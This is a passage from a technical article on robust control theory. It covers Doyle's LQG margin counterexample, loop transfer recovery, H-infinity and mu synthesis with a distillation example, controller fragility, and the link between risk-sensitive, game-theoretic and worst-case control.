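$$g = f\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad k = d\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now let the real input gain be $m$, while the filter continues to assume 1. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) writes out the polynomial whose roots are the closed-loop poles:

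$$s^4 + (d+f-4)s^3 + (df-2d-2f+6)s^2 + \big(d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big)s + 1+(1-m)df.$$

The loop can be stable only if every coefficient is positive. For the last two, this requires

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

As $d$ and $f$ grow, both limits close in on 1.

When $q = \sigma = 60$, both $d$ and $f$ equal 10, and Doyle's two conditions become $0.92 < m < 1.01$. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full Routh–Hurwitz test raises the lower limit to 0.93. An actuator just over 1 percent stronger than modeled therefore destabilizes the loop under the optimal controller. If the controller could measure both states, the same regulator gain would keep the loop stable for every $m$ above 0.2.

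The tolerable increase in gain is below 1/16, or 6.25 percent, for every positive $q$ and $\sigma$, because $d$ and $f$ each exceed 4. Doyle adds that the margins get worse as the relative penalty on control effort shrinks or the assumed process noise grows, two adjustments that designers had often used to try to make a loop less sensitive.

### Where the fragility comes from

The plant has a mechanical equivalent. Without noise, eliminating $x_2$ gives

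$$\ddot y - 2\dot y + y = mu,$$

which describes a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 1, with negative damping that pushes the mass along instead of slowing it. Also $x_1+x_2 = \dot y$, so the cost penalizes the speed of the mass and ignores its position. With both states measured, the regulator applies $u = -10\dot y$. This is ordinary damping and leaves the spring alone, so a stronger actuator does no harm.

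The LQG controller has only a noisy position measurement. For $d = f = 10$, it applies $u = -C(s)y$ with

$$C(s) = \frac{100(2s-1)}{s^2+18s+101}.$$

For slow movements $C$ is about $-100/101$, so the controller pushes the mass away from its resting point with a force of $0.99y$, which cancels 99 percent of the spring force. An actuator 1 percent too strong cancels all of it, and one 2 percent too strong makes the mass drift away, with its displacement doubling about every 16 seconds.

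On the Nyquist plot, $L$ at zero frequency is $-100/101$, about 0.01 from $-1$, so $|S|$ there is 101. The plant has no right-half-plane zero or delay, so the bounds they would impose don't force $|S|$ to be this large. The controller adds a right-half-plane zero at $s = 1/2$. With the plant's two unstable poles at $s = 1$, that zero alone would force a peak in $|S|$ of at least $3^2 = 9$.

Nothing in the optimization penalizes cancelling the spring. In the model, the process noise acts on the mass as a force $\dot w$ with no steady component, so the weakened spring never has to resist a lasting push. Even if it did, the cost would not include the resulting displacement. This design's nominal cost is 8,000, the lowest any controller can achieve on the model. That figure is calculated for $m = 1$, so it does not show that the cost becomes infinite at $m = 1.01$.

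### What one example can prove

Doyle showed that LQG optimality does not guarantee a safe margin, and concluded that designers must check the margins of each design. The result does not mean that every LQG controller is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that, under standard conditions, any given LQG design tolerates some model error, but the amount depends on the plant and can be tiny.

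It is harder to establish how often LQG designs are fragile. Doyle's plant is unstable, and its noise enters both states in exactly the same way, which is unusual. Lehtomaki and colleagues call the example extreme, but they also reproduce a published design that looks reasonable in the time domain despite a phase margin below 10 degrees. They note that some LQG loops have better margins than the corresponding regulator with full measurement.

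Instability of the plant is not essential either. Doyle states that stable plants without right-half-plane zeros can show the same behaviour, though the note does not include one. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) makes the same point alongside a discrete-time version of Doyle's example, in which the gain can rise by only 0.07 percent. (The plant has since become a test case for learning algorithms too, for instance in Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*.)

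A recent case comes from LIGO, which detects gravitational waves. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports that the pure LQG controllers had unacceptable margins, whereas the existing hand-tuned controller met the stability requirements. It remedies this by adding an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem. These cases show that the weakness occurs in real design work, but they cannot show how common it is, because people report them when something has gone wrong.

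### Buying the margin back

Doyle's note suggests a repair, which is to make the filter deliberately worse at its official task. The designer computes the filter gain as if extra noise entered at the plant's input. In the version that Harvey and colleagues give, the assumed process noise $Q_0$ becomes

$$Q_0 + \rho\,bb^\top,$$

where $\rho$ is the intensity of the fictitious noise. In the mechanical picture, this adds a random force with slow components, which was missing from the original model. The filter then relies less on its prediction of how the mass responds to $u$ and more on the measurement.

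As $\rho$ increases, the loop transfer function at the plant's input approaches that of the regulator with full state measurement, and the regulator's margins return. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, presented this procedure, now known as loop transfer recovery. For the example with $d = f = 10$, keeping the regulator gain fixed and evaluating the cost with the original noise gives:

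| Fictitious noise $\rho$ | Stable range of $m$ | Nominal cost |
|---:|:---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 8,000 |
| 124 | 0.72 to 1.10 | 13,800 |
| 7,520 | 0.43 to 1.50 | 68,000 |
| 68,700 | 0.33 to 2.00 | 239,000 |

Making the controller tolerate a 10 percent gain increase raises the nominal cost by about 70 percent. Making it tolerate a doubling, the usual flight-control requirement, multiplies the nominal cost by 30. These figures apply only to this repair, since another design method might reach the same margins with a smaller increase.

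The cost rises because the controller approaches $C(s) = 10s$, which differentiates the position measurement and so amplifies fast sensor noise. In general, recovery inverts the plant and replaces it with the regulator's loop. If the plant has a right-half-plane zero, its inverse is unstable, and the procedure no longer guarantees full recovery.

Course slides from UC Berkeley, *ME233 Sp16 CT4 LQG LTR* (2016), state that the method is not optimal control, because the designer treats the noise intensities as adjustable settings. Stein and Athans (1987), in *The LQG/LTR procedure for multivariable feedback control design*, interpret the result as the optimum of a different problem, a weighted trade-off between transfer functions. The two descriptions are compatible because the recovered controller is no longer optimal for the original cost and noise, but the designer has chosen a new objective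 that accounts for the loop's robustness.

Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that a designer can recover the margins at the plant's input or, by a mirror-image procedure, at its output, but not necessarily at both. Even a recovered phase margin of 60 degrees is inadequate if high feedback gain keeps the loop active at frequencies where the plant's phase is completely unknown.

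## Designing for the worst case with H-infinity and mu methods

Loop transfer recovery restores an LQG controller's margins indirectly, through fictitious noise. In the 1980s, control theorists developed a more direct approach, which is to search for the controller with the best guaranteed performance over a set of possible plants. To use it, the designer has to express the trade-off between performance and robustness in numbers.

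### Disturbances from a set

LQG design assumes that the disturbance has one known power spectrum. Often the designer knows only a set of possible disturbances. In audio equipment, for example, the disturbance may be a narrow-band signal anywhere between 20 Hz and 20 kHz. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed minimizing the largest amplification over the whole set. For a stable transfer function $G$, this is the H-infinity norm

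$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_\omega |G(j\omega)|,$$

or, with several inputs and outputs, the largest gain over all frequencies and input directions.

Minimizing $\|S\|_\infty$ alone achieves nothing for a stable plant. $|S|$ tends to 1 at high frequency with any controller, so the norm can't fall below 1, and a controller that never acts already gives $S = 1$ everywhere. Zames therefore minimized $\|W_1S\|_\infty$, where the weight $W_1$ is large at the frequencies that matter. If the designer knows the plant exactly and it has no right-half-plane zeros, some controller makes this norm as small as desired. If the plant has a right-half-plane zero at $z$, the norm is at least $|W_1(z)|$.

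Suppose the designer knows only that the true plant lies within a distance $\delta$ of the model. Zames proved that the best guaranteed sensitivity never improves as $\delta$ grows. Once $\delta$ is as large as the model, feedback has no guaranteed benefit, because the possible plants then include one that doesn't respond to its input. Zames also warned that controllers optimized for an exactly known plant are very sensitive to model errors. *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness* (Zames and Francis, 1983) then used the same weighted norm to measure both sensitivity to disturbances and robustness to changes in the plant.

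### The small-gain theorem

The H-infinity norm has a property that LQG's quadratic norm lacks: the gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their gains. This leads to the small-gain theorem. If two stable systems $M$ and $\Delta$ form a loop and $\|M\|_\infty\|\Delta\|_\infty < 1$, the loop is stable. To see why, let $g$ be the product of the two gains. A signal shrinks by at least the factor $g$ on each trip round the loop, so everything it leaves behind adds up to at most

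$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

times its original size. The argument does not need linearity, and with a suitable definition of gain the theorem also covers nonlinear and time-varying systems.

The small-gain theorem is nearly useless when applied to the main loop because it ignores phase. For example, the two-lag loop with a gain of 9 is stable but fails the test. The theorem becomes useful when $M$ is the transfer function from the output of the model error block $\Delta$ back to its input. If the true plant is $(1+\Delta W)P$, then $M = -WT$, and the theorem gives the robust stability test from the first section, $|WT| < 1$ at every frequency.

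In the 1960s this condition was known only to be sufficient. Robust control theorists later showed that it is also necessary for that set of errors (Doyle, 1996, *Robust and optimal control*).

### What the designer asserts with each weight

The weight $W_1$ on $S$ is a request. A standard form in Schuster's lectures is

$$W_1(s) = \frac{s/M + \omega_B}{s + \omega_B A},$$

where $A$ is the largest acceptable steady-state error, $\omega_B$ roughly the bandwidth and $M$ the largest acceptable peak of $|S|$. The earlier rules of thumb used $A = 0$ and $M = 2$.

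The weight $W$ on $T$ is a claim of fact about the plant. A distillation study described below uses

$$W(s) = 0.2\,\frac{5s+1}{0.5s+1},$$

with time in minutes. This says that a slow change in a flow may differ from the commanded change by 20 percent, and that the error reaches about 100 percent near 1 radian per minute, which leaves room for about a minute of unmodelled delay.

A designer who makes $W_1$ too ambitious finds out during design, because no controller meets the specification. If $W$ is too small, the computation still succeeds, but the guarantee it returns does not apply to the real plant. Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel, who designed an autopilot with these methods in 1989, called converting specifications into an H-infinity problem the most interesting and difficult step.

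Given the weights, the mixed-sensitivity problem is to find the stabilizing controller that minimizes the peak over frequency of

$$\sqrt{|W_1S|^2+|WT|^2}.$$

Minimizing the peak of $\sqrt{|W_1S|^2+|WT|^2}$ over frequency is easier than optimizing the exact robust performance condition, $|W_1S|+|WT|<1$, and can stand in for it. The sum is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root, so a peak below 0.707 guarantees robust performance.

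### The cost of a less certain model

The simplest example is the plant $1/s$ with a controller that multiplies the error by $k$. Then $S = s/(s+k)$ and $T = k/(s+k)$. Take the weights

$$W_1 = \frac{\omega_p}{s}, \qquad W = \frac{s}{\omega_m}.$$

The first asks for $|S|$ below $\omega/\omega_p$, so a larger $\omega_p$ means better rejection of slow disturbances. The second says that the model may be 100 percent wrong at $\omega_m$ and proportionally less wrong below it. Robust performance requires

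$$\frac{\omega_p + k\omega/\omega_m}{\sqrt{\omega^2+k^2}} < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of the left-hand side is $\sqrt{\omega_p^2/k^2 + k^2/\omega_m^2}$. The gain $k = \sqrt{\omega_p\omega_m}$ minimizes this value, reducing it to $\sqrt{2\omega_p/\omega_m}$, so the designer can ask for any $\omega_p$ below $\omega_m/2$.

| Model 100 percent wrong at | Limit on $\omega_p$ | Gain $k$ | $\lvert S\rvert$ at 0.1 rad/s | $\lvert S\rvert$ at 1 rad/s |
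|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 rad/s | 5 | 7.07 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 2 rad/s | 1 | 1.41 | 0.071 | 0.58 |

Making the uncertainty weight five times larger also multiplies the effect of slow disturbances by five, even though the plant in the calculation is still exactly $1/s$.

A better controller could recover at most part of this. Once $\omega_p$ reaches $\omega_m$, both weights are at least 1 at the frequency $\sqrt{\omega_p\omega_m}$, and no controller can meet the condition.

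### Two Riccati equations and a search

The first general method for solving H-infinity problems, from 1984, required solving several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced controllers with very many states. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the work to two Riccati equations. Their controller has only as many states as the plant and weights together.

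The designer first puts the plant and weights into one model,

$$\dot x = Ax + B_1w + B_2u, \qquad z = C_1x + D_{12}u, \qquad y = C_2x + D_{21}w,$$

where $w$ collects all disturbances and sensor noise, $z$ all the signals that should stay small, and $y$ the measurements. In the simplest case, with the control and noise terms normalized, the procedure is:

1. Choose a target $\gamma$ for the largest gain from $w$ to $z$.
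2. Solve for the stabilizing solutions $X$ and $Y$ of
$$A^\top X + XA + X(\gamma^{-2}B_1B_1^\top - B_2B_2^\top)X + C_1^\top C_1 = 0,$$
$$AY + YA^\top + Y(\gamma^{-2}C_1^\top C_1 - C_2^\top C_2)Y + B_1B_1^\top = 0.$$
3. Check that both solutions exist, that neither has a negative eigenvalue, and that the largest eigenvalue of $XY$ is below $\gamma^2$.
4. If all the checks pass, some controller achieves a gain below $\gamma$, and a formula gives it. Lower $\gamma$ and repeat. If a check fails, no controller achieves $\gamma$, so raise it.

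As $\gamma$ grows, the terms with $\gamma^{-2}$ vanish and the controller becomes the LQG controller. For finite $\gamma$, those terms represent a disturbance that acts against the controller, as in a game. The regulator and the filter are separate problems in LQG, but here the condition on $XY$ couples them, so each may be feasible alone while the combination is not.

An integrator shows all of this in one line of algebra. Let $\dot x = u + w_1$ and $y = x + w_2$, and let $z$ contain $x$ and $u$. Both equations become $X^2(\gamma^{-2}-1)+1 = 0$, so

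$$X = Y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma^2-1}}.$$

The solutions exist for every $\gamma$ above 1, but the coupling condition $X^2 < \gamma^2$ holds only for $\gamma$ above $\sqrt2$, so no controller can reduce the worst-case gain below about 1.414.

The next table lists the controllers the formula produces for this plant, with $u = -C(s)y$, and the average cost of each when the disturbances are white noise of unit intensity.

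| Target $\gamma$ | Controller $C(s)$ | Cost under white noise |
|---:|:---:|---:|
| none (LQG) | $1/(s+2)$ | 2.00 |
| 2 | $2/(s+2.6)$ | 2.38 |
| 1.5 | $9/(s+7.5)$ | 7.1 |
| 1.42 | $123/(s+88)$ | 88 |

The LQG controller has a worst-case gain of 2.41. Guaranteeing a gain below 2 raises the white-noise cost by 19 percent, which many designers would accept. The last few percent of worst-case improvement raise it far more. At the optimum, $\gamma = \sqrt2$, the controller is the constant $\sqrt2$, which passes sensor noise of every frequency to the actuator and makes the white-noise cost infinite. This is one reason to stop the search well short of the optimum.

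### Structured errors and mu

A plant with several inputs usually has several separate errors. One valve may open too far and another not far enough, but an error in the first valve does not move the second, so the error matrix $\Delta$ is diagonal. The small-gain theorem does not use this structure, so its condition guards against every matrix of the same norm.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let the rest of the loop, as seen by two errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, be

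$$M = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 10\\ 0.1 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

at some frequency. The loop reaches the edge of instability when $\det(I-M\Delta) = 0$. For diagonal errors this determinant is $1-\delta_1\delta_2$, so at least one error must reach size 1. But the largest gain of $M$ is 10, and the small-gain theorem therefore guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. An error of 0.1 would indeed be enough if it leaked from one channel into the other. If the hardware rules out such a leak, the designer who relies on the theorem gives up a factor of ten for nothing.

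The structured singular value, $\mu$, removes this kind of conservatism by definition:

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\| : \Delta \text{ has the given structure and } \det(I-M\Delta)=0\}}.$$

If no such $\Delta$ exists, $\mu$ is 0. In the example, $\mu = 1$ for diagonal errors and 10 for a full matrix. The loop is stable for all structured errors of size up to 1 exactly when $\mu$ is below 1 at every frequency.

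The same test covers performance if the designer adds a fictitious error block that connects the weighted errors back to the external disturbances. The real loop meets its performance specification for every plant in the set exactly when the augmented loop stays stable for every error, including the fictitious one. For a single loop, $\mu$ then equals $|W_1S|+|WT|$.

This trick works only if the same norm measures both model error and performance. Doyle calls using one norm for both a compromise, because treating noise as an adversary that always picks the worst frequency would otherwise seem misguided.

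### Computing mu and designing with it

The definition gives no practical way to compute $\mu$, but rescaling the signals gives an upper bound. Let $D = \mathrm{diag}(1,d)$ with $d$ positive. Replacing $M$ by $DMD^{-1}$ leaves the determinant unchanged for every diagonal $\Delta$, so

$$\mu(M) \le \min_D \|DMD^{-1}\|.$$

In the example, setting $d = 10$ makes both off-diagonal entries 1, and the bound equals $\mu$. The bound is always exact for complex errors in up to three full blocks, and numerical evidence suggests that it is close for more than three.

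Engineers design a controller by alternating between two solvable problems. Finding the best controller $K$ for fixed scalings $D$ is an ordinary H-infinity problem, and finding the best $D$ at each frequency for a fixed $K$ is a convex problem. They then fit a transfer function to the scalings, build it into the plant and solve for $K$ again. Most people call this D–K iteration, but the lecture notes *Theory of Robust Control* call it the scalings/controller iteration. It often works well, but the two problems are not jointly convex, so it can stop at a controller that is not the best. The fitted scalings also add states to the controller at each round.

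Calculating $\mu$ exactly is probably out of reach for large problems. Braatz, Young and colleagues showed in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) that any indefinite quadratic program, a type of problem already known to be NP-hard, can be rewritten as a $\mu$ problem of similar size in which some errors are in real parameters such as masses. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every such case in polynomial time. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extends the result to errors that are all complex. These are worst-case results, and Braatz and colleagues expected good approximations for typical engineering problems.

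### A distillation column

Skogestad (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, written with Manfred Morari and John Doyle, put numbers on these ideas. A distillation column separates a mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. The controller adjusts the reflux $L$ (liquid returned to the top) and the boilup $V$ (vapour generated at the bottom). In a deliberately crude model, the two product compositions respond as

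$$\frac{1}{75s+1}\begin{bmatrix}0.878 & -0.864\\ 1.082 & -1.096\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta L\\ \Delta V\end{bmatrix}.$$

The two columns of the matrix are almost opposite, so equal changes in $L$ and $V$ nearly cancel. The plant's gain is 1.97 in its strongest direction and 0.014 in its weakest, a ratio of about 142.

A natural design inverts the matrix, so that each composition responds independently with a time constant of 1.43 minutes. To raise the top composition by 1 unit and leave the bottom unchanged, this controller eventually commands 39.9 units of reflux and 39.4 of boilup. The products depend strongly on the difference between the two, which should be about 0.5. If the reflux is 20 percent too large and the boilup 20 percent too small, the difference is 16. In simulation, both compositions overshot to about 6 before feedback returned the top to 1 and the bottom to 0.

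The inverting controller easily passes the separate tests for nominal performance and robust stability, with values of 0.50 and 0.53 where anything below 1 is acceptable. It fails the test for robust performance, with a $\mu$ of 5.78. Two ordinary single-loop controllers do better, at 1.70, because they don't rely on the cancellation, but they take 30 minutes to correct an error in the weak direction. A controller from a simplified D–K iteration almost meets the specification, at 1.06, but its nominal performance is worse than the inverting controller's, at 0.79 against 0.50.

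Changing the inputs helps more than changing the algorithm. If the controller sets the distillate flow $D$ directly, together with the boilup, a 20 percent error in $D$ is small in absolute terms because $D$ is small. An inverting controller for this arrangement has a $\mu$ of 0.95, so it meets the specification for every allowed error.

That figure assumes the two flow errors are independent. If the analysis treats them as one unstructured block, $\mu$ rises to about 4.1, because the block includes errors in which a change of boilup disturbs $D$. The guarantee would then cover input errors of only about 5 percent instead of 20, and the performance specification would also be about four times looser. An engineer who used the unstructured test would reject a controller that works. In the original arrangement, the structured and unstructured values are the same, so how conservative the unstructured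 test is depends on the plant.

A wrong description of the uncertainty can also make a controller look too good. The physical errors are in the input flows, but modeling the same 20 percent error at the original plant's output instead of its input lowers the inverting controller's $\mu$ from 5.78 to 0.96. Enlarging the uncertainty set can remove a guarantee. When Skogestad allowed the time constants to vary by 35 percent, the same controller's robust stability value rose from 0.53 to 4.77. The controller had seemed able to tolerate almost twice the assumed input errors, but with the larger set it was no longer guaranteed to be stable.

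The set of errors a controller is designed to tolerate can also be too large. If each of the four gains in the matrix could vary independently, an error of 0.7 percent would make the matrix singular and control in one direction impossible. In a real column the gains vary together, so this doesn't happen. In a companion study, Skogestad and Morari found that the error set can be made smaller by controlling the logarithms of the compositions, which strongly reduces the effect of the column's nonlinearity. Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle (1999) later met every objective of a published distillation benchmark in *Two-degree-of-freedom controller design for an ill-conditioned distillation process using µ-synthesis*, paying special attention to how they converted the objectives into weights.

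### How the nominal cost depends on the plant

In the integrator example, a mild worst-case guarantee was cheap and a strict one very expensive. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derived general bounds on this cost for plants whose whole state the controller can measure. Their model is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t,$$

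where $w_t$ is random noise and $\delta_t$ comes from an adversary with limited average power, who has seen everything up to time $t$. The controller minimizes the usual quadratic cost against this mixture. As before, a parameter $\gamma$ sets the adversary's strength, with small values meaning a strong adversary.

They then removed the adversary and bounded how far the robust controller's cost exceeds the nominal optimum. For a fixed plant, the upper and lower bounds both fall as $1/\gamma^4$, because designing against the adversary shifts the controller's gains by an amount proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, and near the optimum the cost grows with the square of that shift. The integrator follows the same pattern, although its controller has only a noisy measurement. Raising $\gamma$ from 4 to 8 cuts its excess cost from 0.0143 to 0.0008, a factor of about 17.

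The steepness of the trade-off depends on controllability, which describes how far inputs of limited energy can move the state in each direction. The upper bound is roughly proportional to $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ measures controllability in the worst direction. The lower bound grows when disturbances can easily excite the closed loop. A plant therefore gives up little performance for robustness if its actuators reach every mode well, but it may give up a lot if they barely reach one of the modes.

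Lee and colleagues checked this on a two-state integrator in which the input moves the first state only through a coupling $\rho$. As $\rho$ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the costs of the nominal and robust controllers shrank steadily. In simulations of a linearized Boeing 747 under purely random noise, the nominal controller performed best and the robust one came close. When the noise had a slowly varying mean, which none of the controllers was designed for, the robust controller beat the nominal, H-infinity and mixed designs.

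The bounds are better for comparing plants than for predicting how much performance is lost to robustness, because they contain large constants and hold only when $\gamma$ is big enough. The adversary adds disturbances but does not alter the plant, so the result does not directly measure the performance lost by tolerating a wrong model. When measurements are incomplete, poor controllability and poor observability compound each other and make the trade-off more severe, according to *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023).

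### Can a robust controller be fragile?

A controller is also implemented in hardware or code, so its own coefficients have errors. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples in which LQG-type, H-infinity and $\mu$ designs became unstable after tiny changes to the controller's coefficients. In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998), Pertti Mäkilä objected that the problem was well known, that the examples were poor, and that a different optimization criterion or implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three objections in a reply published with his comments.

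Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the examples and found that the results differ from case to case. The most extreme example was a $\mu$ controller for a magnetic suspension, which by Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure tolerated coefficient changes of only $1.45\times10^{-13}$ percent. That measure divides the smallest destabilizing change by the length of the whole coefficient vector. The coefficients range from about 1,500 to $8\times10^{17}$, so the largest ones determine almost all of that length. The destabilizing change was an 80 percent change in the smallest coefficient. If every coefficient may vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerates changes of 6.58 percent.

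Another example really was fragile. Its plant,

$$P(s) = \frac{s-1}{(s+1)(s-2)},$$

has an unstable pole at 2 and a right-half-plane zero at 1, so the peak of $|S|$ is at least 3 with any controller. The design maximized how far the loop gain could rise, and nothing else. The resulting loop became unstable if its gain *fell* by 0.35 percent, and its controller tolerated coefficient errors of only 0.14 percent. Moreira and Basilio minimized $\|S\|_\infty$ instead. The gain could then rise by about 50 percent or fall by 25 percent, which is what a peak of 3 guarantees, and the tolerance for coefficient errors went up a hundredfold, to 14.2 percent.

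Tolerance to controller errors and tolerance to plant errors moved together because a gain error in either one changes $L = PC$ in the same way. Keel and Bhattacharyya observed that the fragility usually shows up as extremely poor gain and phase margins, so the routine check that Doyle had recommended for LQG designs would catch most of it. Their examples show that an H-infinity criterion protects only the quantity it includes, and a designer who leaves out one side of the gain margin may lose that side.

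Ordinary margins can miss some implementation errors. In a high-order controller written as one long polynomial, rounding a coefficient may move the controller's poles a long way, a much larger change than a small gain error. Engineers therefore usually build such controllers from short sections in cascade or in parallel, whose poles are less sensitive to rounding.

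## Why worst-case, risk-sensitive and game-playing controllers coincide

For linear plants with quadratic costs, one formula solves three control problems. It limits the worst-case gain from disturbances to errors, which is the aim of H-infinity control. It minimizes the expected exponential of the cost under Gaussian noise, whereas LQG control minimizes the expected cost itself. It also gives the best strategy in a zero-sum game against an opponent who chooses the disturbance and is penalized for its size. A problem with a single time step shows why.

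### One move against an opponent

The state starts at $x$. The controller sees it and chooses $u$, then a disturbance $w$ arrives and leaves the state at $x+u+w$. The cost is the final state squared plus the input squared. An opponent who has seen $u$ chooses $w$ and pays $\gamma^2w^2$ for it, so the controller minimizes and the opponent maximizes

$$(x+u+w)^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2.$$

Start with the opponent, and write $s = x+u$. If $\gamma^2 > 1$, the expression is a downward parabola in $w$ with its peak at $w = s/(\gamma^2-1)$. Substituting that value gives

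$$(s+w)^2-\gamma^2w^2 = c\,s^2, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}.$$

The opponent's best play therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty on the final state from 1 to $c$. The controller now minimizes $c(x+u)^2+u^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c(x+u)+u=0$, so

$$u = -\frac{c\,x}{1+c} = -\frac{\gamma^2x}{2\gamma^2-1}.$$

When the penalty $\gamma^2$ on disturbances is very large, $c$ is close to 1 and $u$ is close to $-x/2$, its value with no disturbance. At $\gamma^2=2$, $u=-2x/3$. As $\gamma^2$ falls towards 1, $u$ approaches $-x$, which cancels the whole state regardless of the control effort.

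This solution also bounds the gain. The opponent can never win more than $\gamma^2x^2/(2\gamma^2-1)$, so for every disturbance

$$(x+u+w)^2+u^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2w^2+\frac{\gamma^2x^2}{2\gamma^2-1} \;\le\; \gamma^2(x^2+w^2).$$

If the unknown starting state counts as part of the disturbance, the worst-case gain is at most $\gamma$.

### An exponential cost instead of an opponent

Now remove the opponent and let $w$ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $C$ for the cost $(x+u+w)^2+u^2$, and let the controller minimize

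$$\frac{2}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{\theta C/2}.$$

The exponential gives very bad outcomes extra weight. For small $\theta$, the expression is approximately the mean of $C$ plus $\theta/4$ times its variance, so control theorists call a controller with positive $\theta$ risk-averse.

The density of $w$ is proportional to $e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the expectation is a constant times the integral over $w$ of

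$$\exp\left\{\frac{\theta}{2}\left[(x+u+w)^2+u^2-\frac{w^2}{\theta\sigma^2}\right]\right\}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the payoff of the game with $\gamma^2 = 1/(\theta\sigma^2)$. The low probability of a large disturbance takes the place of the opponent's penalty for choosing one.

One fact about Gaussian integrals completes the argument. The integral of $e$ raised to a downward parabola equals the peak value times a factor that depends only on the parabola's curvature. The choice of $u$ changes the peak but not the curvature, so minimizing the integral over $u$ is the same as minimizing the maximum over $w$. Evaluating the integral confirms it:

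$$\frac{2}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{\theta C/2} = \frac{(x+u)^2}{1-\theta\sigma^2}+u^2-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1-\theta\sigma^2).$$

With $\theta\sigma^2 = 1/\gamma^2$, the coefficient of $(x+u)^2$ is $c$. The last term doesn't contain $u$, so the best $u$ is again $-cx/(1+c)$.

For $x = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the solutions are:

| $\gamma^2$ | $\theta$ | Input $u$ | Opponent's $w$ | Mean of $C$ | Variance of $C$ |
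|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| infinite | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.57 | 0.14 | 1.51 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | −0.92 | 0.83 | 1.85 | 2.03 |

The first reduction in variance barely worsens average performance, and later reductions worsen it more and more, as in the integrator example of the previous section.

### From Jacobson to H-infinity

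In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) found the link between exponential costs and games, well before H-infinity control existed. His controllers were linear, but their gains depended on the noise covariance, which does not affect the gains of an ordinary linear-quadratic regulator. He also solved the case of negative $\theta$, where the controller is risk-seeking and the other player chooses disturbances that help it. In the one-step problem with $\theta\sigma^2 = -1$, the controller supplies only $-x/3$, on the assumption that the disturbance will also contribute $-x/3$.

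According to *iRiSC* (2021), the argument about peaks and integrals is a lemma of Jacobson's, and it applies at each time step in turn. Whittle used the lemma in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981) to extend the theory to noisy, incomplete measurements, where a modified separation principle still holds with a modified Kalman filter.

The connection to H-infinity control came later. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, considered all the controllers that keep the worst-case gain below $\gamma$. Among them, they showed, the steady-state risk-sensitive controller is the one that maximizes an entropy integral. For a loop with one disturbance and one error signal, related by the transfer function $H$, this entropy is

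$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\ln\left(1-\frac{|H(j\omega)|^2}{\gamma^2}\right)d\omega.$$

It is never positive, and it becomes very negative if $|H|$ stays close to $\gamma$ over a wide band. For large $\gamma$ it is approximately minus the LQG cost. A companion article, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988), gave formulas for the whole set in terms of two Riccati equations.

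Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard developed the deterministic game version in a book on H-infinity design. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the three-way equivalence as a single lemma for finite horizons and plants that may change over time. All three problems have the same optimal gains if the weights match, the risk-sensitivity parameter is $1/\gamma^2$, and the noise covariance is $DD^\top$, where $D$ is the matrix through which the disturbance enters.

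### An opponent who changes the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the same mathematics to describe people who do not trust their own models. Let $P$ be the nominal model and $Q$ some other one. The relative entropy $D(Q\|P)$, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from $Q$ would reveal that $P$ is wrong. With the sign of the cost reversed, the Gibbs variational principle that Pacelli and Theodorou used gives

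$$\frac{2}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{\theta C/2} = \max_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\frac{2}{\theta}D(Q\|P)\right\}.$$

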